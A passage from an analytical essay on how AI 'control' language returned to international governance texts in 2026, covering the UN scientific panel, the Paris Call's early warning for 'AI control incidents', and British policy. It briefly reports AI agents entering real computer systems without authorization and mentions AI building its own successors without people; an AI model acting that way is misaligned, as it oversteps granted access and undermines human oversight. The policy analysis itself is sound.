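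The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Paris signatories had looked forward to, also presented its first report in Geneva. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the software tasks AI agents can manage were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Delegates therefore had a finding about control from a body their own governments had created, but no proposed wording to adopt.

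"Frontier" had meanwhile become a legal term in the United States. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", whose developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. This sets a threshold of some kind, but outsiders cannot check it. The administration's use of the word in its own rules suggests that it objected in Paris and New Delhi more to international oversight than to the vocabulary.

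### How control returned

On 22 September the Dutch government published a call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Either measure would go well beyond the summit texts.

Macron then convened a remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November. Canada released the resulting declaration that day as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version followed as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This "Paris Call" is separate from the statement of February 2025 and from the summit series. Its signatories wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders" and that their risks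 are "therefore inherently global". They also credited "policymakers, researchers, and AI companies" with laying the groundwork, but this shows little about who wrote the text.

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes the declaration's passage on control, in which governments and companies promise "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare different companies' models. The declaration is non-binding, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said such promises would never work without regulators to follow them up, "because it hasn't worked before".

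In Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency describes further commitments. Developers are to plan ways of interrupting their models, and evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. The phrase "loss of control" may come from the presidency's summary rather than the declaration. At Bletchley, the host used the phrase in its own papers, while the agreed text used milder wording.

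| Text | Date in 2026 | Endorsed by | Frontier AI | Control | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | no | no | no |
| New Delhi company commitments | 19 February | AI companies | in the title | none reported | none reported |
| Call published by the Dutch government | 22 September | leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | yes | in the press headline | none reported |
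| Paris Call | 9 November | 18 leaders and 11 AI company heads by late November | yes | "AI control incidents" | none reported |

The count of 18 leaders and 11 company heads comes from Macron's video message to the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November. In the message, he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments at the summit to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Early reports named Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Finland among the Paris Call's supporters, but not the United States or China.

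The new wording has not become standard. Three days after the Paris Call, ministers from Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which refers to the "safety and security risks" of "increasingly capable AI systems" and promises cooperation on "advanced AI".

### What brought it back

Scientists' advocacy cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers had been warning governments about control since 2023. Their most authoritative statement of the case, the February report, came out just before governments signed the New Delhi text. Their evidence did get stronger, and some of it reached officials. At a meeting of governance specialists in July, participants told Tanner and colleagues that international forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the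 UN panel's report. This is a plausible explanation for the choice of subject in the autumn texts, though the participants had no part in drafting them.

Company leaders also had access all year. In New Delhi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told delegates that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and the declaration did not change. By November, leading developers were warning about their own systems. Such a warning is more persuasive from a company than from a professor because it hurts the company's reputation. But the companies also stood to gain, since the Paris Call asks governments for legal frameworks that give developers "certainty".

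The new development that summer was AI agents entering real systems without authorization. The wording of the Paris Call fits this cause better than the other two. It deals with "incidents", which must happen before anyone can report them, whereas Bletchley's signatories had written of "issues of control", which can be hypothetical. The Call also groups cyberattacks with control, and an agent that breaks into someone's computers involves both. G7 leaders had discussed incident sharing in June, so the summer's events probably added control to a plan France was already pursuing.

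Before the 2025 summit, Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot had said there was "no evidence" of AI systems escaping human control. After several cases of agents entering systems without permission, an official could no longer dismiss the subject that way, even though such an agent has not escaped control for good. Mistral, whose chief executive had sat on the French commission that treated frontier risk largely as hype, was among the companies that signed in November.

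France had another reason to change its mind, because language about controlling AI had become useful to its policy, whatever Macron thought of the danger. In 2024, French officials suspected that talk of frontier risk protected the American companies that already dominated AI. In New Delhi, Macron said France did not want to depend on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model, and by November he was proposing safety principles as a condition of market entry, which would give Europe leverage over the same American companies.

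The smaller group probably made agreement easier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued after Paris for separate talks among fewer countries, and 18 leaders agreed on a warning system after 92 endorsers had agreed on nothing about control. But the incidents happened between the two texts, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the size of the group.

The British case is better documented. On 9 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, already wanted AI to be a main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but his government's account of the Paris meeting gave equal weight to benefits such as cancer treatment. Three weeks later, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he made it a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and warned of AI that could build its own successors without people. The Beijing scientists had made AI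 building its own successors without people one of their red lines in 2024.

Downing Street attributed the prime minister's view to conversations "over recent days" with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. He was also thinking about a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The institute's letter is advice from scientists inside government, and in few other cases since 2023 are both the advice and the resulting policy on record within days of each other. But he heard from the institute and the companies in the same week, so even here it is hard to separate the scientists' influence from the companies'.

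Thresholds have not come back, and the closest thing to them is the Paris Call's standard format for risk assessments. It would address one weakness of the Seoul commitments, which allowed two companies to comply with thresholds that nobody could compare. Burnham promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and he wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. The next AI summit is due in Geneva the same year, and no draft of its text seems to be public.
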